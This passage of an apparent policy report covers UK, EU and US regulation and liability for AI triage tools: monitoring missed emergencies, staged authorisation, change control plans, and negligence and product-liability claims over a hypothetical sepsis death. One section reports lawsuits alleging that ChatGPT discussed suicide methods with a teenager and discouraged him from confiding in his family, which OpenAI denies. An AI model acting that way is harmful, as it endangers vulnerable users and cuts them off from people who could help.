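The reporting period starts when the maker becomes aware of an incident, so a maker that never looks for missed emergencies has few deadlines to meet. Makers can also dispute which incidents they must report. If a company says its tool catches 95% of emergencies, it may claim that the tool is working as described when it misses one. Regulators could rule out this argument by requiring makers to report every confirmed miss.

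The American exemption for doctors' offices matters for triage because a family doctor is often the first person to learn that the software was wrong. The EU's AI Act will add a similar reporting duty for high-risk AI that isn't a medical device, such as dispatch software. These device deadlines don't cover a general chatbot with no medical purpose.

### One hundred missed emergencies

Suppose 200,000 people each contact a service once in a year. If 1% have emergencies and the software under-triages 5% of those, it misses 100 of 2,000 emergencies. If one in ten of the affected patients or families complains and half of those complaints reach the maker, the maker learns of five missed cases. If it assumed there were no others, it would estimate the software's sensitivity at 99.75% instead of 95%.

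Linking each request to later hospital and death records would find many more patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients appear in those records within a week. The other 20 might recover at home, pay for private care or die in circumstances that require an inquest, which can delay registration of the death for months.

The 80 missed cases aren't labelled as errors. If the software's specificity is 90%, it correctly leaves 178,200 people without an emergency unflagged. If 0.3% of them need a hospital that week for a new or unrelated problem, their records add about 535 to the 80. Clinicians would have to read about 615 records to find the misses. At 20 minutes each, that is 205 hours, or five to six weeks of one person's work.

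It is safer to check for a fixed set of dangerous diagnoses, whatever the original complaint was, than to check only for those that match it, such as heart attacks among people who reported chest pain. The narrower check would shorten the list, but it would miss the man whose complaint the app recorded as a cough.

The NHS is unusually well placed to do this because its app identifies users by their NHS number, which hospital records also include. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a project in which participants explored whether the Federated Data Platform, which connects data across NHS organisations, could help monitor an AI tool that summarises patients' notes. The platform might also help monitor AI triage. A general chatbot usually has no NHS number or equivalent for the people who ask it about symptoms.

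Even with linked records, one service may be too small to detect that an update has made its software worse. Suppose the miss rate rises from 5% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the service would need data on about 2,200 emergencies before the update and 2,200 after it, and each set would take more than a year to collect. In the year after the update, the software would under-triage about 40 more people. The MHRA report warns against treating clinical importance and statistical significance as the same thing.

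If 1% of the NHS App's 3.5 million monthly visits to online consultation services were emergencies, the app would reach 2,200 emergencies in two days, though their outcomes would not be known for at least another week. Practices using the same product should therefore pool their data.

A tool's maker can rerun a fixed set of written emergencies after each update. It can also watch for a sudden fall in the share of users the tool sends to an ambulance, or a rise in the share who make contact again within 48 hours. These checks don't measure missed emergencies, but they can show within days that something has changed.

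### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. A year later, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations on regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the supervised first stage to a learner driver's L-plates.

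Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes several of the recommendations, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes more of them. These matter most for first-contact systems:

| Recommendation | What it could change for a GP triage tool |
|---|---|
| Improve how regulators decide what is a device and which class it belongs in | The maker might no longer be able to put the tool in class I on its own declaration |
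| Identify the version of each device in use | An investigator could tell which version gave a patient the wrong advice |
| Report performance more regularly, including any decline | The maker would report falling sensitivity before the regulator heard of a death |
| Improve the Yellow Card scheme | Staff and patients could report bad advice more easily |
| Let the public search for safety information on each device | A practice could check for known incidents before it bought the tool |
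| Fine makers that break the law | Failing to monitor could cost a maker money |
| Set out each side's risk controls in contracts | The practice and the maker would know who had to watch for which fault |
| Give healthcare providers an "AI readiness" toolbox | The practice could check whether it was able to run the tool safely |

Each entry in the public search should show how many contacts the product handled and how the maker looked for errors. In the example above, a maker that linked its records would report 80 missed emergencies, while one that waited for complaints would report five and look sixteen times safer.

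When organisations share responsibility, each task also needs a named person responsible for it. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomes shared responsibility in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) because managing the risks of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". But in our man's case, the maker has the log, the hospital has the diagnosis and the practice has the discharge letter. If nobody has the job of combining these records, each organisation could do its own part properly and the fault would remain.

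*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (Flashman, 2026) describes the report as "a rebalancing of evidence towards the post-market phase". The FDA's discussion paper considers a similar rebalancing. This approach suits triage only if the evidence collected after launch includes patients' outcomes.

### The government's timetable

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (UK Government, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, though no draft appeared to be public in early December. In 2027 the MHRA will begin consulting on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. A roadmap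 with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

The government has accepted the Commission's recommendation that the MHRA introduce staged authorisation, but has committed only to "exploring" it, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). NHS England's own triage tool is due to reach every NHS App user by April 2028, so even if the consultation leads to new legislation, the tool could be in use across the country before the new classes apply.

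The AI Airlock, the part already under way, is a regulatory sandbox in which the MHRA works with makers on real products to find where the current rules fall short. It began as a pilot in April 2024, and its second phase accepted seven products from 51 applications. The government is funding the third phase for three years. According to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026), that phase will explore how to monitor AI devices safely after deployment. A triage tool would be a good candidate because its most dangerous errors leave little trace in its own records.

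### Updates approved in advance

Under traditional device rules, a maker may need a new assessment for each significant change to a product. That suits a hip implant but not software that changes every month. Before launch, the maker can instead write a predetermined change control plan that describes a range of future updates, the limits on each, and the tests each must pass. Once the regulator or outside examiner approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it.

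A plan for the app in our example might let the maker add everyday phrases for chest tightness and reword questions. Before each release, the maker would have to test the app again on a large set of emergency cases and show that sensitivity had not fallen below a fixed level. The plan would not let the maker extend the app to children or remove a clinician who had been checking every case.

Congress wrote these plans into American law in 2022, and the FDA has approved one for UpDoc's insulin app. European device law has no direct equivalent, though the AI Act makes some allowance for changes that a maker planned before its first assessment. Britain's regulations don't yet formally provide for the plans, but the MHRA supports them. In February 2026 it brought together regulators, clinicians and companies to try the idea on three products, one of which helps pharmacies triage suspected skin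 cancers. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, not the agency's policy.

Participants felt that a plan should not cover any change whose effects the maker can't adequately monitor. This is a demanding test for triage, because a maker without access to hospital records can't measure its miss rate before or after an update. On this view, such a maker should get little freedom to update without review. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) records that members similarly agreed in March to consider how to build surveillance into the plans.

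Small changes can also add up. If a plan lets each update raise the miss rate by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous version, ten updates could take it from 5% to 7% without breaking the rule. The maker should therefore compare every new version with the one the examiner first assessed. The workshop's participants strongly agreed that makers need to track cumulative change, but they were unsure how much should trigger a new assessment.

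### A new model beneath a certified product

Many products run on a language model that another company controls. Suppose a company sells a triage tool that an outside examiner has certified, and the model's developer gives 90 days' notice that it will retire the version the tool uses. The tool's name, screens and instructions will stay the same, but a different model will interpret patients' words.

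The product maker tests the replacement and finds that it does better on average but misses more cases of worsening asthma. This is plausible because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed sharply on the asthma vignette from the ChatGPT Health study. The maker has to fix the problem and may have to ask the examiner to review the product again. If this takes four months, the maker has to switch the tool off for a month or run a version that nobody has approved. A maker that had declared its own tool to be class I could decide for itself that the new model was good enough.

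A change control plan would probably not solve this. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought such a plan could cover small changes to a product's instructions but, in most cases, not a switch to a different version of the underlying model. They also worried about changes that a product maker can't see. The model's developer might adjust a filter or a setting without renaming the model, and the product maker would find out only by testing. Running a few hundred fixed test cases every night would cost little and would catch large shifts, but not a small rise in rare errors.

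In its contract with the model developer, the product maker can ask for fixed versions and a period in which both the old and new versions are available, as well as notice of changes. If the new version proves dangerous, the maker may need to go back to the old one, which it can't do after the developer has withdrawn it.

The last resort is to return the task to staff. Workshop participants doubted that this would always be realistic, since staffing and routines change once software takes over. A practice that has cut its reception team can't rebuild it quickly. Participants also found it unclear who must keep the service running in such a case, because NHS safety standards put strong duties on the deployer while device law has a different emphasis.

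### Patients as test subjects

One objection to staged authorisation is that it tests products on people who never volunteered. People who join a drug trial normally consent after an ethics committee has reviewed the study, and they can refuse and still get the usual treatment. Someone who opens the practice's app with a tight chest may not know that the software has only provisional permission. The HRA (2026), which regulates health research in England, asked for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research, a classification that would affect what patients must agree to.

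Supporters can reply that unsupervised use is already happening. Smart Triage allocates appointments without staff, and millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health. Holding back supervised products until their makers have complete evidence would not stop this use, and it might push patients towards tools nobody monitors.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban such products until they are proven, but it doesn't excuse poor supervision. Since patients can't easily avoid their practice's tool, a product released in stages should protect them better than the products already in use. Patients should know that they are using the tool and be able to phone instead, and staff should check each disposition before the patient acts on it. The deployer should also decide in advance how many errors would end the trial.

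Under those conditions, a first stage of 20,000 contacts would include about 200 emergencies. If the software missed 5% of them, staff could correct those ten errors before any caused harm. If it missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. That result could justify adding more practices, but not removing the staff who check the software.

The comparison with a learner driver depends on the instructor staying alert. The MHRA report found that people may check a device's answers less carefully as they get used to its being right. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a person can remain "nominally responsible" for a decision that the system has in practice already made. The workshop's participants suggested tracking how long clinicians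 spend on each review. A more direct test would be to add invented emergencies with deliberately wrong ratings to the queue and count how many of the errors clinicians catch.

According to HTN, the Commission suggests starting with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. That is safer for the first patients, but results from well-staffed practices may not hold in a practice with one overworked partner.

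### Who has time to monitor

Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, a charity that supported the Commission's research. She said in the MHRA announcement that "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at this scale. A rough calculation suggests that individual practices don't have them, and that it would be a mistake to ask practices to do this monitoring.

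An average English practice receives about 1,300 online requests a month. At the rates in the earlier example, software triaging them would miss about eight emergencies a year. A GP who reread 5% of the requests, at five minutes each, would spend more than five hours a month on the task and find a missed emergency about once every two and a half years.

A national team could do far better with linked records. If AI triaged all 8.3 million requests that practices receive in a month, reading every suspicious match would take about 8,500 hours. Reading one in ten would take about 850 hours, or roughly six full-time clinicians. At a 5% miss rate, those clinicians would find more than 300 missed emergencies a month, enough to compare products and notice quickly when a widely used one got worse.

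Practices would still have to look for local hazards that a national team can't see, such as a dashboard that no one is checking. The Commission wants contracts to make these tasks clear so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", HTN reports. Even with a clear contract, receptionists would need time to do this work, so the price of the product should include the cost of the practice's share of the monitoring.

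Specialist companies can do some of the monitoring. The head of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals and so stands to gain from stricter requirements, said in the same MHRA announcement that performance can change once a system is in routine use. But such a company would need patients' outcomes as well as the product's logs to find missed emergencies. NHS England could combine the two for its own triage tool. It would then be counting its own errors, so it should let an outside team check the count and publish the result before each expansion of the rollout.

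## Liability when someone is turned away

Monitoring can show that software turned a sick person away, but it doesn't settle who is liable for the harm. Suppose a 44-year-old woman rings an NHS trust's urgent-care line and an AI voice agent answers. One company built the agent on another company's general model, and a doctor at the trust watches a dashboard of the night's calls. The woman says she has a fever, can't stop shivering and has hardly been to the loo all day, and that her husband thinks she is "talking funny". She has early sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The agent classifies her illness as flu and tells her to see her GP in two days if she is no better. The doctor never opens the call, and the woman dies the next night.

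### One death and four possible defendants

Her husband can't sue the agent, because English law doesn't treat AI as a person. He can sue the trust, the doctor, the product maker or the model developer. To win a negligence claim, he has to prove that the defendant owed his wife a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below a reasonable standard (breach), and that she would probably have lived otherwise (causation).

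The fullest account of how English courts might handle such a claim is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published it in July 2026. The statement covers only harm that nobody intended. It concludes that existing law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It doesn't bind judges, but courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on this one.

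An NHS trust is the easiest defendant to sue. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours. He left after 19 minutes, not knowing that a nurse would have seen him within half an hour, and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading answer. A trust that uses software in place of a receptionist would find it hard to argue that it owes callers a lesser duty of care.

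A hospital's duty to its patients is also "non-delegable", meaning that the hospital remains responsible even if a contractor does the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that a trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps. So the husband may not have to prove that the trust chose the agent carelessly. He would still have to prove that the agent was at fault, and the trust would reply that early sepsis resembles flu and that a competent nurse might have given the same advice. GP practices probably owe a similar duty, since the Court of Appeal held in *Hughes v Rattan* (2022) that the owner of a dental practice owed one to an NHS patient treated by self-employed dentists.

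The claim against the doctor is weaker. Under the Bolam test, a professional isn't negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, provided their view is logically defensible. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects this test to remain central. If the agent had marked the call as urgent and the doctor had ignored it, the husband would have a good case. But if 400 calls came in overnight and nothing distinguished hers, few colleagues would have opened it either. Even if an employed doctor were negligent, the trust would normally pay.

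Doctors can also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, for no logical reason, doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. By the same reasoning, a trust might one day have to defend keeping a telephone queue that callers abandon instead of using AI.

The product maker faces a greater risk of liability. Whittaker writes that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for careless work, and Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the developer's exposure grows as the system does more without human involvement. The husband would need to identify a careless decision, such as leaving out a question about urine or testing too few sepsis cases. The maker's hazard log could help him if it lists sepsis as a danger. The maker might reply that it tested the agent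 properly, published its miss rate and told the trust to have staff check the calls.

The model developer has the strongest defence in negligence. According to Whittaker, the developer is unlikely to be liable for uses of a general model that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. Here the product maker chose to use the model for triage and should have tested it. The husband's claim against the developer would be stronger if the developer had advertised the model for triage or changed it without warning.

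If his wife had asked a general chatbot instead, there would be no trust or product maker to sue. The developer could hardly claim that a health question was unforeseeable, but it is much less certain that the developer owes a duty of care to everyone who asks one.

### Would a human have caught it?

A careless defendant is not liable for a patient's death if the patient would have died anyway. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), three night watchmen arrived at a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One of the men died of arsenic poisoning within hours. The judge found the hospital negligent but dismissed the widow's claim because her husband could not have been treated in time.

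Suppose that out of 100 patients like the woman with sepsis, 20 would die even if they reached hospital that night, and 70 would die if they waited. Of the 70 who die after waiting, 50 (71%) would have lived with prompt treatment. That is more than half, so her husband can prove this part of his case and recover full damages. If the figures were 45 and 80, only 35 of the 80 deaths (44%) would be avoidable, and he would get nothing. English courts don't award damages for the lost chance itself in such cases, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), although courts in some American states do.

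He also has to show that better care at first contact would have sent her to hospital. Suppose a competent nurse who heard the same words would have sent 65 callers in 100. A judge who decided the two questions separately would answer yes to both, but one who multiplied the probabilities would get 46% and dismiss the claim. The trust can't defend itself by showing that its own nurses often miss sepsis, because the court compares the agent with competent care, not with the care the trust would have given.

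Expert witnesses usually know that the patient died, which makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were. It would be fairer to mix the recording with 50 ordinary calls and ask experienced nurses to triage them all. The husband's experts could also rerun the call on the agent, but only if the maker had kept the version that answered. The system may never have logged what the woman said. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the draft statement, predicts that courts will deal with such gaps as they do in other technical cases.

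Several careless parties may have contributed to one death. If the agent delayed the woman's care by a day and a hospital then took four hours to give her antibiotics, the hospital and whoever is responsible for the agent could blame each other. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final statement added a possible answer. Where no single failure was enough to cause the harm or necessary for it, the claimant may only have to prove that a defendant's failure "materially contributed" to it. In a close precedent, *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital's delay in treating a patient's appendicitis let sepsis build up. The Privy Council held the hospital liable because the delay had contributed to the damage to his heart and lungs.

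### Disclaimers, ignored advice and regulatory approval

A recorded message that "this service does not replace medical advice" would not protect the trust much. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. Californian law is similar for hospitals. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission.

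A warning can still affect whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice. The warning matters more for a general chatbot than for the trust's line, which exists to tell callers what to do. Even in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where only money was at stake, the tribunal didn't expect a customer to check the chatbot's answers against the rest of the website.

If the agent had added, "If you become confused, ring 999," the trust could argue that the woman was partly to blame for not ringing. The Taskforce accepts that courts can reduce damages for this reason. Its example, as given by Mishcon de Reya, is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. But sepsis causes confusion, so the symptom the woman was told to watch for would stop her from noticing it. If the agent had clearly told her to go to hospital at once and she had understood but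 stayed at home, the claim would probably fail altogether, because the advice was right.

Regulatory approval seldom protects a maker completely. In Britain and the EU, it is evidence that the maker took care, but a court can still find the product unsafe. In the US, the protection depends on the route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a class III device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection to a device with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA had mainly checked its equivalence to an older device. A triage tool would more likely take the 510(k) route, so its maker should expect to defend it in court.

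### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product, meaning one less safe than people are entitled to expect, claim without proving that anyone was careless. In Britain this route is probably closed to the husband, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and the Taskforce doubts that software on its own qualifies. Clyde & Co notes the odd result that AI inside a radiology machine may be a product while a clinician's chatbot may not. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, plans to review the definition.

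The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the developer of the agent's model. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes an exception for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

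If the woman had rung a similar line in Germany after that date, her husband could, once he had made a plausible case, ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence such as test results and call logs. If the maker refused, the court would presume that the agent was defective. Under the directive, a maker's surveillance records could become evidence against it. Reed Smith warns companies that they may also have to disclose internal legal advice, because many EU countries don't treat messages from in-house lawyers as confidential.

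*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists other presumptions. A court may presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. That would help the husband if the agent had talked nonsense, but calm advice to rest doesn't look like a malfunction. He has a better chance with the rule for technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the death, is *likely*. The maker can then try to prove the opposite.

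The directive also lets courts presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. For AI triage, this presumption will be weaker at first, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Makers have two good arguments left. The first is that an agent that misses some cases isn't necessarily defective, since no triage method catches everything. The husband could answer by showing that the agent gives the same wrong advice whenever a caller mentions those symptoms. The second is that the harm came from information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective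 product. The new directive still excludes pure information. Triage software is different because it chooses its questions and advice for one caller, but courts will have to decide when advice from software counts as pure information.

### Which countries are ready

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. The table shows the position Reed Smith found in late summer, with later information from Januschewsky for Germany and Austria.

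| Countries | Progress |
|---|---|
| Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania | Law adopted |
| Germany | Parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bill in parliament, with adoption likely in the autumn |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden | Draft law prepared |
| Austria | Consultation ended on 12 November, with no government bill by 4 December |
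| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Early steps, with no published draft |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress |

An EU directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has put it into national law, so a delay may leave a family in Spain relying on the older rules. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under those rules.

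National laws will also differ. Most of the countries that Freeman and colleagues discuss will let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale, but Finland's draft won't. A maker might try this defence for an unpredictable language model, but it should fail if testing the model on a few hundred sepsis cases would have exposed the fault. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier to use. Business groups are uneasy about the presumptions, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that one group has asked the European Commission for guidance on them.

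The directive is aimed at makers and sellers, so a claim against a European hospital for choosing or supervising an agent badly still depends on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Companies can be punished for breaking the AI Act, but the Act doesn't provide compensation for the dead woman's family.

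### What 761 respondents thought

The British commission on AI in healthcare asked about liability in its call for evidence, and the MHRA (2026) summarised the 761 responses. In each main group, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the current law on liability was insufficient or had gaps, but the groups disagreed about how bad it was. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public called existing law unfit for AI, compared with about half of healthcare professionals and providers. Most industry respondents (62%) thought it worked in most cases but left some uncertainty, and 14% thought it sufficient. People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't represent the country.

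Respondents agreed more on sharing responsibility than on who should pay. Some wanted the professional to be liable, others the provider that deploys the AI or the manufacturer. One industry organisation wanted responsibility to depend on "who controls what", and a healthcare professional wanted liability to depend on control and reasonable reliance. When responsibility is shared, a bereaved husband may not know whom to sue, and the parties can spend years blaming one another.

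The call for evidence invited respondents to consider cases where a professional wrongly overrides a correct AI or wrongly follows an incorrect one. The woman with sepsis fits neither, because no professional looked at the advice before she acted on it. The responses are therefore less informative about first-contact systems than about tools that advise doctors.

### Suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

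The best-known American suits over harm from chatbots concern suicide rather than missed illness. Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts, and no court appears to have ruled on an AI that wrongly told a patient to wait. The suicide cases still matter for triage because they raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. At that early stage, she declined to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component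 maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California the same month, several of them over suicides.

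The Florida judge's distinction between design and ideas would be hard to apply to the sepsis case. "See your GP in two days" is a statement, and American courts have protected publishers of wrong statements. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The husband's lawyers would therefore do better to attack the design. They could argue that the agent had no question about urine, no rule for confusion and no way to alert the doctor.

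OpenAI's defence would also be less useful to the maker of a triage line. The woman with sepsis used the service as its maker intended, and it never urged her to seek urgent help.

### Contracts that shift the loss

The trust may pay the husband and then try to recover the money from the product maker. Their contract usually decides whether it can. The maker may have promised to cover such claims (an indemnity) or limited what it will pay. Suppose the trust settles for £600,000 and the contract caps the maker's liability at one year's fees, £40,000. The trust would bear the other £560,000, even if the fault was entirely in the maker's software.

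Without an indemnity, the trust can ask a court to divide the loss under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but a cap in the contract will normally still apply. A large health service can negotiate better terms than a single GP practice. The product maker, like the practice, may have little bargaining power and be unable to change the model developer's standard terms. Losses can then fall on whoever had the least bargaining power, largely regardless of who could have prevented the death. The husband isn't bound by any of these contracts and can still sue the maker directly.

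### Insurance that may not cover AI advice

In England, state-backed schemes pay clinical negligence claims against NHS trusts and, for NHS work, GP practices. So if the husband won against the trust, he could expect to collect his damages. Product makers and private clinics usually depend on commercial insurance, which is less certain to pay.

Many insurance policies don't mention AI. Clyde & Co calls this "silent AI", because the wording neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes a loss that AI advice contributed to. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* also lists this among the unresolved problems. A software company can have two policies and still have no cover for the woman's death, because its policy for professional errors may exclude bodily injury while its general liability policy excludes professional advice. These exclusions make sense when software companies only cause clients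 financial losses and injuries to patients come from clinics, but triage software can also injure patients.

Some insurers whose policies did not mention AI are now excluding it. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered them clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy through the company Armilla in 2025 for claims over AI tools that perform worse than the insurer expected when it assessed them. That policy could help if an update had made the agent worse at recognising sepsis, but it might pay nothing if the agent had missed sepsis at the same rate since launch.

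A buyer should ask to see the maker's insurance policy and check that it covers injury from AI advice, up to a realistic sum. Insurers could improve safety by charging less to makers that test their models on many emergencies, but they can't yet price rare failures well because there have been few claims and the models keep changing. An insurer may therefore add an exclusion only because it doesn't know the risk.

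### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

In October 2026, American provider groups told the FDA that tech companies should be responsible for generative AI devices because makers are "best equipped to evaluate them", Vaidya reports. The FDA can set conditions for selling a device but doesn't decide who compensates patients. Still, the groups' argument resembles one the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that liability should fall on the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply because this gives that party a reason to do so.

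Suppose 300 organisations use the agent that missed the woman's sepsis. The maker could add questions about urine and confusion, and retest the agent, for £60,000. If each organisation instead paid £20,000 a year for nurses to listen to every call about a fever, the total would be £6 million a year. The provider groups are plainly right about this error. A judge might also call the maker negligent for not acting. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a precaution is required when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

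B < P × L

If the questions had a one in ten chance of preventing a death while the product was in use, and society valued preventing that death at £2 million, their expected benefit would be £200,000, more than three times the cost of the fix.

Developers' best answer is that they don't control everything that happens to a patient. The industry organisation that wanted responsibility to depend on who controls what was making this point, and it is also right. A small change in the story moves the cheapest precaution to someone else:

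| What went wrong | Who could prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The agent never asks about urine or confusion | The product maker, with one change for every customer |
| The model changes without notice and starts treating shivering as flu | The model developer, by giving notice |
| The developer gives notice, but nobody retests the agent | The product maker |
| The agent rates the call as urgent, but nobody watches the dashboard at night | The trust, which sets the rota |
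| The doctor sees an alert and dismisses it without listening | The doctor, or the trust if there are too many alerts to check |
| The agent tells the woman to go to hospital, and she stays at home | The woman, if she is well enough to understand |

The principle is more useful for dividing the cost than for deciding whom the family should sue. Her husband can't know which row applies until he sees the logs, which the defendants hold. The trust's non-delegable duty partly solves this, because he can claim from the trust and leave it to pursue the others. That works only if the trust's contracts let it recover the money. Otherwise the maker doesn't pay for an error it could have fixed for £60,000.

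The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost may be unable to pay damages. A start-up with ten employees can close after one large claim, so liability gives it little reason to prevent a second death. Compulsory insurance would help if the policy covered AI advice.

Liability also discourages only one kind of error, turning away someone who needs care. The woman's husband can sue because an error by an identifiable system killed her. If the maker responds by sending every caller with a fever to hospital and another patient dies waiting for an ambulance, that patient's family will probably never learn why and couldn't prove it. Courts can't correct this by awarding damages, so whoever buys or regulates the system has to limit over-triage as well.
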